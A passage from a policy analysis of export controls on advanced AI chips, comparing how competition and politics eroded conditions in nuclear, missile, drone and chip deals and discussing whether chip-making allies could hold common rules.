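| Enrichment ban and Additional Protocol for Saudi Arabia | Reactors yes; no known offer of enrichment | Dropped both | Reactor sales and relations with the kingdom |
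| Licence conditions on G42's chips | Not on that scale | Removed the need for licences | Help against Iran, and investment |
| Ban on H200s for China | Only in part | Allowed some sales | Lobbying, revenue and diplomacy with Beijing |

Competition explains why the United States changed its rules on drones and satellites, because rivals had already delivered the goods by then. But France and Russia signed nuclear agreements with India only after the United States had persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to let them, so in that case the United States created the competition itself.

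The UAE is the clearest example of motives other than competition among suppliers. BIS didn't mention a Chinese offer when it explained the July 2026 rule. It would also have been odd for G42 to break with Huawei if it had a good Chinese alternative.

How a compute deal can protect its conditions depends on why the supplier would relax them. If the reason is a rival's offer, the supplier can match that offer and keep its other conditions, but if a president wants to reward an ally, no amount of export finance will preserve them. Under rich countries' agreement on export credits, a government may already match a competitor's easier loan terms if it notifies the others. Congress could similarly let the Commerce Department relax a security condition on chips to meet a rival offer, but only after officials had described the offer to Congress, in secret if necessary. In the case of Saudi enrichment,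 such a rule would have forced the administration to describe a Russian or Chinese offer or give a different reason.

### Whether chip-making countries could hold a common line

Common rules among suppliers have slowed this kind of erosion. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies kept shared lists of technology that they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. Some banned sales still went through. Most famously, Toshiba's machine-tool subsidiary sold equipment for making quieter submarine propellers to the Soviet navy. But a Soviet buyer could rarely play one Western government against another openly.

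The nuclear and missile export control groups suggest that whether competition weakens conditions depends most on which suppliers are members. The Nuclear Suppliers Group includes Russia and China, so its guidelines cover nearly every country that can sell a reactor. The Missile Technology Control Regime left China out, and China took over the drone market that members had declined to supply. Neither group's rules are legally binding, so even a member may sell what the guidelines discourage, as Turkey did.

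For AI chips, a useful supplier group could be small. Taiwan makes the most advanced processors, South Korea makes most of the fast memory they need, and the Netherlands and Japan supply machines that chip factories can't easily replace. The Dutch and Japanese governments tightened their controls on some of these machines in 2023, after American pressure. The Business Times links Huawei's difficulties to years of American restrictions on foreign production tools. Controls on the machines therefore help preserve the conditions on chips by limiting how many chips a rival can offer.

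Congress is considering a harder version of this policy. The MATCH Act, another proposal for the annual defence bill, would press allied equipment makers to adopt American restrictions or face wider American controls. That might get them to comply quickly, but it would also give Dutch and Japanese companies the same reason to stop using American parts that satellite makers once had. An agreement that the Dutch and Japanese governments helped to write would take longer to reach but would probably be easier to keep.

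Such a group could not do everything the nuclear one does, because China would be outside it. Russia and China accept limits on selling enrichment technology partly because neither wants more countries to have nuclear weapons. China has no similar reason to hold back chips while it is backing a campaign to export them. The members could agree to require the same inspections and customer checks of every Gulf or Asian buyer, but Huawei could still sell to those buyers without requiring any.

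They would also have to resist their own largest member, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group failed to do over India.
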